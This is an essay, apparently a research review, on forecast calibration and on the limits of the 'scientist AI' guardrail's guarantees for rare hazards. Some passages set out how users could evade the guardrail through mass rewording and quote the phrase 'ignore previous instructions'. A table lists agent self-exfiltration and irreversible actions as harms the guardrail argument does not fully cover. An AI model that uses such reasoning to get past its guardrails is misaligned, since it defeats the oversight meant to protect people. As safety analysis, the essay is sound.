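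Kadane defended the Bayesian position by arguing that a complete Π would already include the forecaster's response to every possible record, so a bad record would give no reason to depart from it. A finite record also cannot contradict a claim about an infinite one. But Kadane admits that no human could write down such a Π, so the defence applies to an ideal that real forecasters can only approximate.

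Dawid had left open whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happens. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none is. The chance of rain could depend on the forecast through a rule that never returns the same number. For example, the rule could add 0.5 to any forecast below 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from any other. It would then rain on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and every other forecast would also be off by 50 percentage points. The randomised forecaster described earlier avoids a similar trap only because its opponent has to commit before seeing the exact forecast.

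Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* argues that the sequences on which a forecaster fails are not exceptional, so an opponent of this kind is less contrived than it may seem. The forecaster faces a weak test. It only has to be right on average on the days when it gives snow a probability of at least 0.5, and also on the days when it gives less. Belot imagines two players who take turns adding days to an infinite weather record. The second player tries to spoil the forecaster's calibration by making it snow exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. If the forecaster has been right on average over 100 days of low forecasts, another 100 low-forecast days, all with snow, bring its average error to at least 0.25. The second player repeats this strategy at every turn, so the average error never settles at zero, whatever the first player does. Because the second player can always win, the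 set of sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated is negligibly small in the topological sense ("meagre").

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance, because Bayesian agents must be certain they will succeed at tasks where failure is typical. One example is deciding whether an endless string of zeros and ones will eventually repeat itself. If no finite amount of data could settle the question for an agent, then for most strings, in the topological sense of "most", the agent never stops changing its mind.

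The objection depends heavily on defining "typical" topologically. Zaffora Blando points out that the sequences in which the frequency of heads converges to one half also form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. By this standard, even the law of large numbers fails on typical sequences. Zaffora Blando also shows that Bayesian learning succeeds on typical sequences for several natural classes of problems, though every sufficiently complex class includes problems for which it does not.

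Other defenders change the framework. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* argues that most of the worry disappears if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Bayesians who drop this rule can doubt that they will reach the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines this response and cases in which an agent becomes ever more certain of a false hypothesis. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) notes that most of these defenders accept Belot's demand for open-mindedness and attack other assumptions.

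Belot's result does not show that a forecaster is likely to fail in our world, because "typical" here does not mean "probable", and the defences do not show that it is likely to succeed. Even if a Bayesian is entitled to be certain of its calibration, that certainty gives no independent evidence to anyone who doubts its prior.

### A model that fits its data and fails outside them

Dawid identified a case in which the forecaster's confidence is justified. If the true process is one the forecaster's model allows, the prior rules out none of the processes in that model, and data can distinguish between them, then under mild conditions the forecasts become calibrated. But Belot recounts a 1963 result by David Freedman that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, a forecaster whose prior includes the truth can still converge on something false.

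A forecaster with a misspecified model can pass a calibration test and still be wrong. In Dawid's example, a forecaster treats the days as independent, although each depends on the one before. Suppose it rains on 90% of the days after a rainy day and on 10% of the days after a dry one. It then rains on half of all days, so the forecaster settles on a forecast of 50% and its ECE goes to zero. Checking only the days after rain would expose the error, because it rains on 90% of them.

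Selecting particular cases from the data doesn't help if the error lies outside the data. Suppose the harm from a chemical depends on the dose, and the forecaster considers only theories 1 and 2 in the table below, but theory 3 is true. The test consists of 10,000 low-dose cases, 100 of which end in harm.

| Theory | Risk at low doses | Risk at high doses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
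| 3 (true) | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The data are about 35 trillion times more likely under theory 1 than under theory 2. If the forecaster began with equal confidence in both, it is now almost certain of theory 1 and gives every dose a risk of 0.01. Its forecast matches the observed frequency in the test cases exactly, and any error found by splitting those cases by dose would be due to chance. But at high doses, the true risk is 50 times the forecast.

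Adding theory 3 to the list helps, but the amount depends entirely on the prior. Theories 1 and 3 agree at low doses, so the data can't change the odds between them. With prior probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 for the three theories, the forecast for high doses becomes

(0.45 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.55 ≈ 0.099.

This forecast is still too low, but it is high enough for a guardrail to block the answer at most reasonable thresholds. If theory 3 instead starts with a probability of one in a million, the forecast stays almost exactly at 0.01. A longer test at low doses would not change either forecast. The case for the scientist AI therefore has to include an assumption about how well its learning converges on the questions asked in deployment.

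### Which record applies to a new question?

Even without a prior or a model, one could try to judge a new question by the record of similar ones. But a question belongs to many groups, and their records can disagree. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a user with a verified laboratory asks for the exact quantities needed to make a compound about which nobody has published any data. An evaluator might have these (invented) records:

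| Group | Tested questions | Harmful answers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Users with a verified laboratory | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Requests for exact quantities | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Compounds without published data | 12 | 3 | 25% |

All four frequencies are correct. With a blocking threshold of 1%, two of them would lead to releasing the answer and two to blocking it. The narrowest group seems the most relevant, but it has only 12 cases, so its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

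Combining the groups does not solve the problem, because the frequency in each group does not determine the frequency among questions that belong to several groups. If only two of the tested requests for exact quantities came from users with a verified laboratory, the table could show the same figures whether both were harmful or neither was. The question at hand belongs to all four groups, and there may be no tested question that does.

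A calibration score uses the questions that received the same forecast as its reference class. This is convenient because every question then belongs to exactly one class, but a new question may have little in common with the others in its class except the forecast. Dawid discusses Harry Roberts's attempt to define the true probability of rain as the frequency of rain on days that are identical in all relevant respects. Dawid doubts that anyone could select such days in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection.

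*The calibration question* (1984) goes further and calls long-run frequencies irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event, which seems too strong. If a forecaster has understated the risk in every group that a new question belongs to, we have good reason to distrust its forecast on that question. A good record in those groups is weaker evidence, since the new question may differ from the earlier ones in a way that affects the forecast's accuracy.

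### How calibration changes on unfamiliar data

Experiments can partly answer whether calibration carries over to unfamiliar questions. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions. Calibration got worse as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling fitted to ordinary photographs worked well on those, but did not reliably correct calibration on corrupted ones. Averaging the forecasts of several separately trained networks preserved calibration best.

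Calibration can be worse on unfamiliar cases even when the overall mix of cases stays the same. In 2023 Miao Xiong and colleagues examined 504 image classifiers and found that they tended to be more overconfident on images with few close neighbours in the data. Temperature scaling did not remove the difference. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding in medicine, where language models make more false statements about rare conditions that their training data hardly cover.

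Newer training methods can make calibration carry over to some other subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems. The training also produced a lower ECE than the best method that states confidence only once on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The paper treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, separately as a more extreme shift from the training data, and describes calibration on unfamiliar data as still challenging.

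More capable models tend to be better calibrated, though not always. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, and two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and some newer models did worse than older ones.

### Calibration on hard questions

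Ideally, an evaluator would measure calibration as difficulty increases by comparing forecasts with true probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* with a test called LifeEval. They told a model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the age at death. The model then gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the real age. American life tables supply the actual probability for each guess, so the evaluator doesn't have to judge the forecast by a single death.

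The 11 models, all from 2024 and 2025, were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. With a margin of 1 year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

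The effect makes the average depend on the mix of questions. If 32% of the questions had a margin of 1 year and the rest had a margin of 20 years, the models' average confidence would match their average chance of being right. On a test of only the hardest questions, they would be overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the life tables may have been in the training data. It is also obvious from the question that guessing an age to within one year is hard, whereas the difficulty of a dangerous question that looks routine is not obvious.

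Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields, produced much larger errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models had a calibration error above 70% when no model answered even 30% of the questions correctly. Part of this error arose because the exam's makers rejected candidate questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. Selecting questions this way makes even a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. The problem is smaller for later models that played no part in the selection.

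Faulty questions also distort the result, because a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, confirmed 668 of the questions, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate on the new version. A change of that size explains only a small part of a calibration error above 70%.

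A model that answered three quarters of an exam correctly would have a calibration error of only 25% even if it claimed to be certain of every answer. Calibration on a fixed set of questions can therefore improve just because models get more of the answers right, and such an improvement is weak evidence of how well calibrated they will be on the next set of hard questions.

### Forecasts about open problems

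Open mathematical problems are a good test of calibration on unfamiliar questions, because nobody knows the solutions in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of proving or disproving. The model stated its probability of success on each, then worked on all of them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were faulty.

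| Stated probability | Conjectures | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0% |

The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 conjectures, but its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored. Still, the forecasts contained useful information. A conjecture that the model solved had a higher forecast than one it did not solve about 71% of the time, and the success rate was more than three times as high for forecasts of at least 0.75 as for lower ones.

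The model chose the conjectures itself, which probably made the overconfidence worse. Anyone who uses noisy estimates to pick the most promising options will tend to pick ones that were overestimated. But this doesn't excuse the overconfidence, because a forecaster that states true probabilities stays calibrated on any set it chooses by its own forecasts. Khaitan and colleagues also note that several conjectures were related, so the results amount to fewer than 87 independent observations, and that the study did not test forecasts below 0.5. A guardrail would mostly use forecasts in that range.

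### Counting kinds of questions

Testing a forecaster on many kinds of question can support the assumption that its calibration carries over to the next kind, but the sample size is then the number of kinds, not the number of questions. Suppose a forecaster stays well calibrated on ten new kinds of question out of ten, with thousands of answers in each. If the next kind is like a random draw from the same source, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance that calibration fails there. Lowering that bound to 0.001 would take about 3,000 kinds without a failure. Even then, the bound may not apply to a hazard nobody has thought of, because such a hazard may not resemble a random draw from the kinds of question that evaluators chose to test.

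*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a paper on training models to report their confidence more accurately, warns that people may trust a well-calibrated model more readily. If they trust a model because of its good record on familiar questions, its errors on unfamiliar questions or rare events could do more harm than the same errors from a model known to be overconfident.

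## What does the scientist AI proposal promise about rare questions?

The 2026 paper on the scientist AI gives two reasons to trust the Predictor. First, with enough training, it should rarely be near-certain where the Bayesian posterior is not. Second, training should be very unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors combine into a large, coordinated harm. Neither argument rules out a single wrong answer to a rare question, as the paper acknowledges for both. An earlier bound, from 2024, covers every question, but it needs a prior that gives some weight to the true theory, and a guardrail that uses it can block almost everything.

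### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues consider average calibration too weak because it allows confident falsehoods. They compare the Predictor with its target on each query instead. Let Q be the probability that the Predictor states, P the probability under the posterior, and ρ a small number. The Predictor fails on a query if

Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ, or Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ.

For example, with ρ = 0.01, the Predictor fails if it gives a risk below 0.005 when the posterior risk is above 0.01. It is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries on which it fails goes to zero as training continues.

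For small risks, this is a better standard than ECE. Whenever the stated risk Q is less than half the posterior's risk P, the query is a failure for any ρ between 2Q and P. For example, stating 0.001 where the posterior gives 0.01 hardly affects the ECE, but it is a failure for every ρ between 0.002 and 0.01. The definition also counts each query separately, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

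The proof that the Predictor is epistemically cautious (Proposition 4.14) rests on Assumption 4.13, which says that the Predictor converges to the posterior in probability over deployment queries. This means that the share of deployment queries with |Q − P| > δ shrinks to zero during training, for some margin δ that also shrinks to zero. On every failure, Q and P differ by more than ρ/2, because one is below ρ/2 and the other above ρ, or the reverse near 1. Once δ falls below ρ/2, every failure is therefore a query with |Q − P| > δ, so the share of failures also goes to zero.

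The promise depends almost entirely on this assumption. The assumption covers the queries that users will send, so it presumes that performance in training carries over to deployment, which a calibration record cannot show. It doesn't specify how fast training reduces error, so a developer can't use it to work out how much training is enough. Nobody can check the assumption by counting failures either, because the exact posterior is too hard to compute.

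An advantage of the proposal is that developers can use computation to bring the Predictor closer to the posterior without needing observed outcomes, so they could train it on questions about disasters that have never happened. Under the proposal, they must give questions about harm at least a minimum weight in training. But that minimum applies to harm questions as a whole, so a particular kind of hazard may still get very little weight.

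### One query in a million

Bengio and colleagues call their guarantee "distributional" in Remark 4.15, meaning that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some queries, as long as those queries are rare. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody had tested. The comparison suits the guardrail, which matters most in untested conditions.

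Suppose the Predictor answers 100 million queries and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 in total. Suppose also that 1 in a million, or 100 in total, are critical, meaning that the guardrail should block the answer and that releasing it could cause serious harm. The Predictor could fail on all 100 critical queries and still be right on 99.99% of queries overall. The overall failure rate would have to be at most 1 in 100 million to guarantee that the Predictor fails on at most 1% of the critical queries.

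The failures need not fall on the critical queries. If they were spread evenly, the expected number among the 100 would be 0.01. But the image classifiers described earlier were more overconfident on images with few close neighbours in the data, and a question about a new hazard also has few close neighbours. The guardrail's check for harm before every release makes harm questions common, but this doesn't help much because those with a high true risk are still rare.

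A distributional guarantee would be enough if the failure rate were so low that the system would be unlikely to fail even once in its lifetime. At a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per query, a system that answers a billion queries has at most a 1% chance of failing at all. It would then not matter which queries were rare. The paper does not estimate what failure rate any amount of training would achieve.

### When users search for the errors

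These figures assume that users do not look for failures. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can reword the request until the guardrail lets it through. If each new wording has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. A program can easily make that many attempts. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries, so a wording that works once will usually work again, and the user can publish it. A query that was very rare in the original mix may then become common. The design allows the surrounding software to keep a history of requests, which it could use to stop such users.

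The convergence assumption formally covers whatever queries users send, including rare ones, but it is much harder to believe when people choose queries because the Predictor gets them wrong. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries out of scope, although they expect the design to give some protection. The Predictor treats text such as "ignore previous instructions" only as a record that somebody wrote those words. This helps against attacks that rely on the Predictor following instructions, but not against a question whose danger it fails to detect.

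In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, given before the paper came out, Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless" because there will always be a way around an imperfect guardrail. He proposes training an AI agent and its guardrail together so that the agent does not learn to exploit the places where the guardrail is uncertain, though developers cannot do the same with human users.

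### Hazards the posterior misses

Epistemic caution measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior, and the posterior can be wrong. In the earlier example of a chemical tested only at low doses, the posterior risk at high doses was 0.01, but the true risk was 0.5. A Predictor that copied this posterior exactly would have no failures by this measure. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

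They do make assumptions that connect new questions with old ones. At least one of the causal models under consideration must be correct. The data must eventually reveal everything that observation can reveal about the causal structure. And every future event must follow a mechanism that has already operated. The last assumption is plausible, since a new compound obeys the same chemistry as the old ones. But it helps only if the data show how the mechanism behaves under the new conditions, such as high doses.

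In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether a model trained on verified facts from the hard sciences would also work in areas such as psychology, where Wiblin could imagine it "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that the model would fail by lacking confidence, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. That is reassuring for a question that could easily go either way, but a forecaster with no specific knowledge about a rare harm should state the base rate, which may be 0.001. A low probability can therefore mean either that the forecaster knows the answer is safe or that it knows nothing about the hazard.

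The same gap affects the paper's safety theorem, because the theorem defines dangerous Predictors by the posterior's probabilities. If the posterior assigns too little probability to a hazard, a Predictor that releases the hazardous answers does not count as dangerous. The safety argument therefore also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the added risk of the whole deployment below a set limit. Checking each answer separately does not ensure this. If 100 released answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05 and the effects add up, the total rise of 5 multiplies a small risk by almost 150.

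### Harms that need many errors

The paper's main answer to the errors that remain is that the harms it addresses would take many of them, all pointing the same way. Choose a harm H, and call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures their overall distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every step of training, the theorem then says

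probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. Within each band, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, and the overall probability is a weighted average over the bands. The difficult part is to show that R and C are small.

For R, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. H is severe psychological harm to many initially healthy users. Causing H might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

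For C, they point out that training rewards a Predictor only for fitting a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Training therefore doesn't directly favour errors that serve a harmful plan, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only through accidental correlations. They argue this rather than measure it, because neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

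The theorem does not require errors to be independent, but the tiny number in the example depends on independence, and one simple fault can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that gives the same probability of harm whether or not a reply is released never detects a rise in risk, so its guardrail accepts all 10,000 replies. An untrained network could easily have this fault. R might therefore be large if the chatbot itself steers users towards harm. The argument is more convincing when the harm has to come from the Predictor's own answers, because the errors must then fit a plan as well as be numerous.

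### Harms that need only one error

Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. They also exclude deliberate misuse by people. The probability in the chatbot example is 10^(−20,000) because the coordinated harm requires every one of the errors. For a harm that takes a single mistake, the same calculation gives 0.01. There may also be many chances to make that mistake. Suppose 1,000 different answers could each cause a disaster, and the Predictor has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one. The chance that it misjudges at least one is 99.996%.

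The paper's geometric version of the argument shows the same contrast. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow of fixed length in a space with one dimension for each query. If the arrow's direction is random, the m dimensions that matter for a harm contain on average m/d of its squared length, where d is the total number of dimensions. If d is 10,000 and the harm occurs only if those m dimensions contain at least five times their average share, the probability of reaching that threshold is below 10⁻⁸⁹ with 100 relevant dimensions and about 0.025 with one. The huge number of possible queries therefore makes dangerous Predictors rare only if the harm depends on many of those queries. Bengio and colleagues add that even this rarity could disappear if the harmful errors lie in directions that training hardly penalises.

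| Harm | Guardrail errors needed | Does the coordination argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual manipulation of many users | Thousands, over many conversations | Yes |
| Concentration of wealth or computing power through a long deception | Many, all consistent with one another | Yes |
| An AI agent copies itself to an outside server | Many if this takes a long plan, one if a single command is enough | Partly |
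| An AI agent takes one irreversible action, such as cutting a hospital's power | One | No |
| A user learns the missing step for making a toxin | One | No |

The first three rows are based on harms the paper discusses. The last resembles LawZero's toxin example, described earlier. The paper also includes harms that would require one very large error instead of many small ones, but understating a small risk tenfold can be enough to release a dangerous answer.

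An appendix to the paper gives a simpler result for harms that a single error can cause. With unlimited training, the Predictor matches the posterior, so its guardrail is as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still fail on rare queries, and the posterior may still assign the hazard too low a probability.

### A cautious maximum over theories

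In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a guarantee that does not average over questions. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. The committee's average estimate of a risk may be far too low, but its highest estimate cannot be below the true risk. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method takes the highest estimate from the theories that are plausible enough.

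To choose them, rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ highest risk under any theory kept,

for every question and at all times. The 1 − δ refers to the data that the world happens to produce, not to a share of the questions. The bound therefore covers a question about a rare hazard just as it covers a common one. This is the one-sided certificate that a guardrail needs and that a calibration score cannot provide.

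The bound holds because data rarely make the true theory look extremely implausible. On average, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability never rises as data arrive, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Similarly, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the probability stays above that level, it also stays above α, and the theory remains in the set.

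In the dose example, theory 3 was true and predicted a risk of 0.5 at high doses. With a prior probability of 0.1 for theory 3, the posterior average was only 0.099. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005. Theory 3 has a posterior probability of about 0.18, so the method keeps it and the bound is 0.5. With a prior of one in a million, the posterior average was almost exactly 0.01, but the bound is still 0.5 as long as α is below 0.00000005.

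But the designer does not know which theory is true or how much prior weight it has. With an α that low, any theory with a posterior probability above 1 in 20 million can block an action, and some strange theory may predict disaster from almost any action. If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, there is no guarantee.

The 2024 paper has another version for data that are independent draws from one distribution. It selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk. Given enough data, this theory's estimate is an upper bound on the true risk, but the result does not establish how much data is enough. The result also holds only if all the theories make different predictions about the data. Theories 1 and 3 make the same predictions at low doses, so it does not cover them if all the data come from low doses.

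Bengio and colleagues tested both versions in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards and tended to pick those it expected to give the highest rewards. Each run lasted up to 25 steps, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run. The guardrail blocked actions with an estimated risk above a limit. Over 10,000 runs, the version with the ranked theories blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average.

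The researchers also compared estimated and true risks while the agent chose its actions at random. Even for large α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an action had a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, as can happen with average calibration. This does not contradict the theorem. With the simulation's 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing.

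### Margins and abstention

The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses the Predictor's approximation of the posterior instead of this maximum, with safety margins to allow for errors. Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody can compute the exact posterior by arguing that an approximation is enough if its error is at most δ. The guardrail can then release an answer only if the stated risk is more than δ below the limit. If δ is not smaller than the limit, the guardrail will never release anything. The paper's error bound also holds only with high probability, so the exceptions could again include every critical query.

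Their other reply is that the system should abstain when it is very uncertain. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes a Predictor that gives a confidence interval around each probability and rejects questions it cannot answer reliably. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a recorded talk (Bengio, 2025), explains how to ask for such an interval. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is already either true or false, even though nobody can yet say whether the harm will occur. A Predictor could in principle learn to judge such statements with confidence. The system should not act unless the Predictor is sure that the risk is below the limit.

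This protects against hazards that the Predictor classifies as unfamiliar. If it misclassifies a hazard as routine, its interval may be narrow as well as wrong. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the uncertainty estimates need no hard guarantee because the mathematical guarantees come from elsewhere. But those guarantees are against coordinated harm and do not cover a single unintended error.

In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls missing hypotheses "the really serious danger" because they lead to confidently wrong predictions about harm. A network that gives a plausible theory almost no probability will almost never generate it, so checking the theories it does generate will not reveal the omission. Bengio proposes searching more widely than the network's own probabilities suggest, and including every theory in the scientific literature.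 The network would then miss only theories that people have missed too. This would help a great deal with known hazards but less with new ones.

Abstaining must also be safe. The 2026 paper assumes this and says that cases where abstaining is unsafe need a separate analysis. For example, a doctor who urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact may do harm without an answer.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the wider proposal, objects that a system cannot find the correct causal model from observations alone and would have to act in the world or start from causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio's essay accepts that even unlimited observations can be consistent with several causal models, and gives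 this as a reason to keep all of them. But if those models make different predictions about a new action, the action's estimated risk depends on the models' prior weights, as in the dose example.

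## What other evidence could support trust in an answer to a rare question?

Breaking a question into steps that people can check separately gives the most direct support for a single answer, because a rare event is often a chain of more common ones. Coherence tests and targeted searches can show that a forecaster is wrong, but they give only weak evidence that it is right. Tests on subjects missing from the training data show how well it handles novel questions. A forecaster can also decline to answer, but only if it can identify the questions it should decline.

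### Probabilities that have to agree

A coherence test compares a forecaster's answers with one another, so nobody needs to know the outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a model that forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The last probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. Someone who buys a one-dollar bet on each narrow range at these prices, and sells one on the wide range, gains about 3 cents whatever the stock does. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when it fits some probability distribution.

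Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest guaranteed profit for 15 models. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the question could make a model's forecasts ten times as incoherent.

Making a model more consistent on one test does not necessarily make it more consistent on others, or more accurate. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events and of their negations. Each pair should sum to 1, but in 11% of cases the sum was off by more than 0.2. Telling the model to consider both versions together cut this to 3%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*,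 built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to make them consistent with each other. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

Matta and colleagues tested whether a model stays at least as confident when a question is made easier. They used two-part questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?", and easier versions that supplied the answer to the first part. Anyone who can answer the full question can answer the easier one, so confidence should not fall. When they measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, it fell on 31% of the questions. When the model stated its confidence in words, it fell on only 4.9%, but mainly because the model claimed to be nearly certain of almost every answer.

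Matta and colleagues point out two possible explanations for the 31%. The model's beliefs may be incoherent, or agreement between samples may measure those beliefs poorly. Chance probably contributes too, since two shares based on 16 samples each can easily differ by an eighth even when the underlying rates are equal.

Newer models follow some rules well and others badly. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that five models rated a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts in 0% to 10% of cases. But, worryingly for a guardrail that has to judge chemicals, the models reversed the order in 28% to 33% of cases where a larger dose should have a larger effect.

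The test closest to the scientist AI is by Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or it can consider several possible explanations and average over them. The two routes should agree, because the law of total probability requires

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X given z),

where z runs over the possible explanations. In one item, a newspaper reports that a textile plant will stay open. The newspaper is careful with probability 0.258, and the chance that the plant closes is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The direct answer should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

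Potash put such questions to seven current models without special training for this task. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two routes differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Several others had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. Each model's direct answers had two to five times as much error when the routes clearly disagreed as when they nearly agreed. Part of this difference is inevitable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A guardrail could still use the disagreement as a warning, even on a question that nobody has asked before.

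### Coherent and wrong

These tests are weakest at the small probabilities that a guardrail needs. Potash treats every answer below 0.01 as 0.01, so a disagreement between 0.001 and 0.01 would count as none. Paleka and colleagues use a score that is more sensitive near 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p and its negation the probability q, the score is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ),

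and anything below 0.01 passes. A forecaster that says 0.001 for harm and 0.99 for no harm has contradicted itself by a factor of ten. Its score is 0.0047, so it passes.

A stricter threshold would catch that case, but no threshold would catch a forecaster whose answers are wrong but consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks.

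The same can happen with a hazard. Suppose a forecaster gives a new compound a 2% chance of being toxic, and puts the risk of harm at 40% if it is toxic and 0.2% if it isn't. The law of total probability then gives

0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.01.

If the forecaster also says 0.01 when asked directly, it passes. But suppose the compound's structure, stated in the question, shows that it is certainly toxic, so the true risk is 0.4. Rewording the question or asking about its negation would not reveal the error, because all the answers depend on the same mistaken 2%.

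Incoherence can therefore disqualify a forecaster. Passing coherence tests is weak evidence of accuracy, since more coherent models tend to forecast better. It is even weaker evidence in the case of the scientist AI, because training penalises inconsistency, so a fully trained Predictor should pass these tests even where its prior or its data make its answers wrong.

### Withholding a subject or a period

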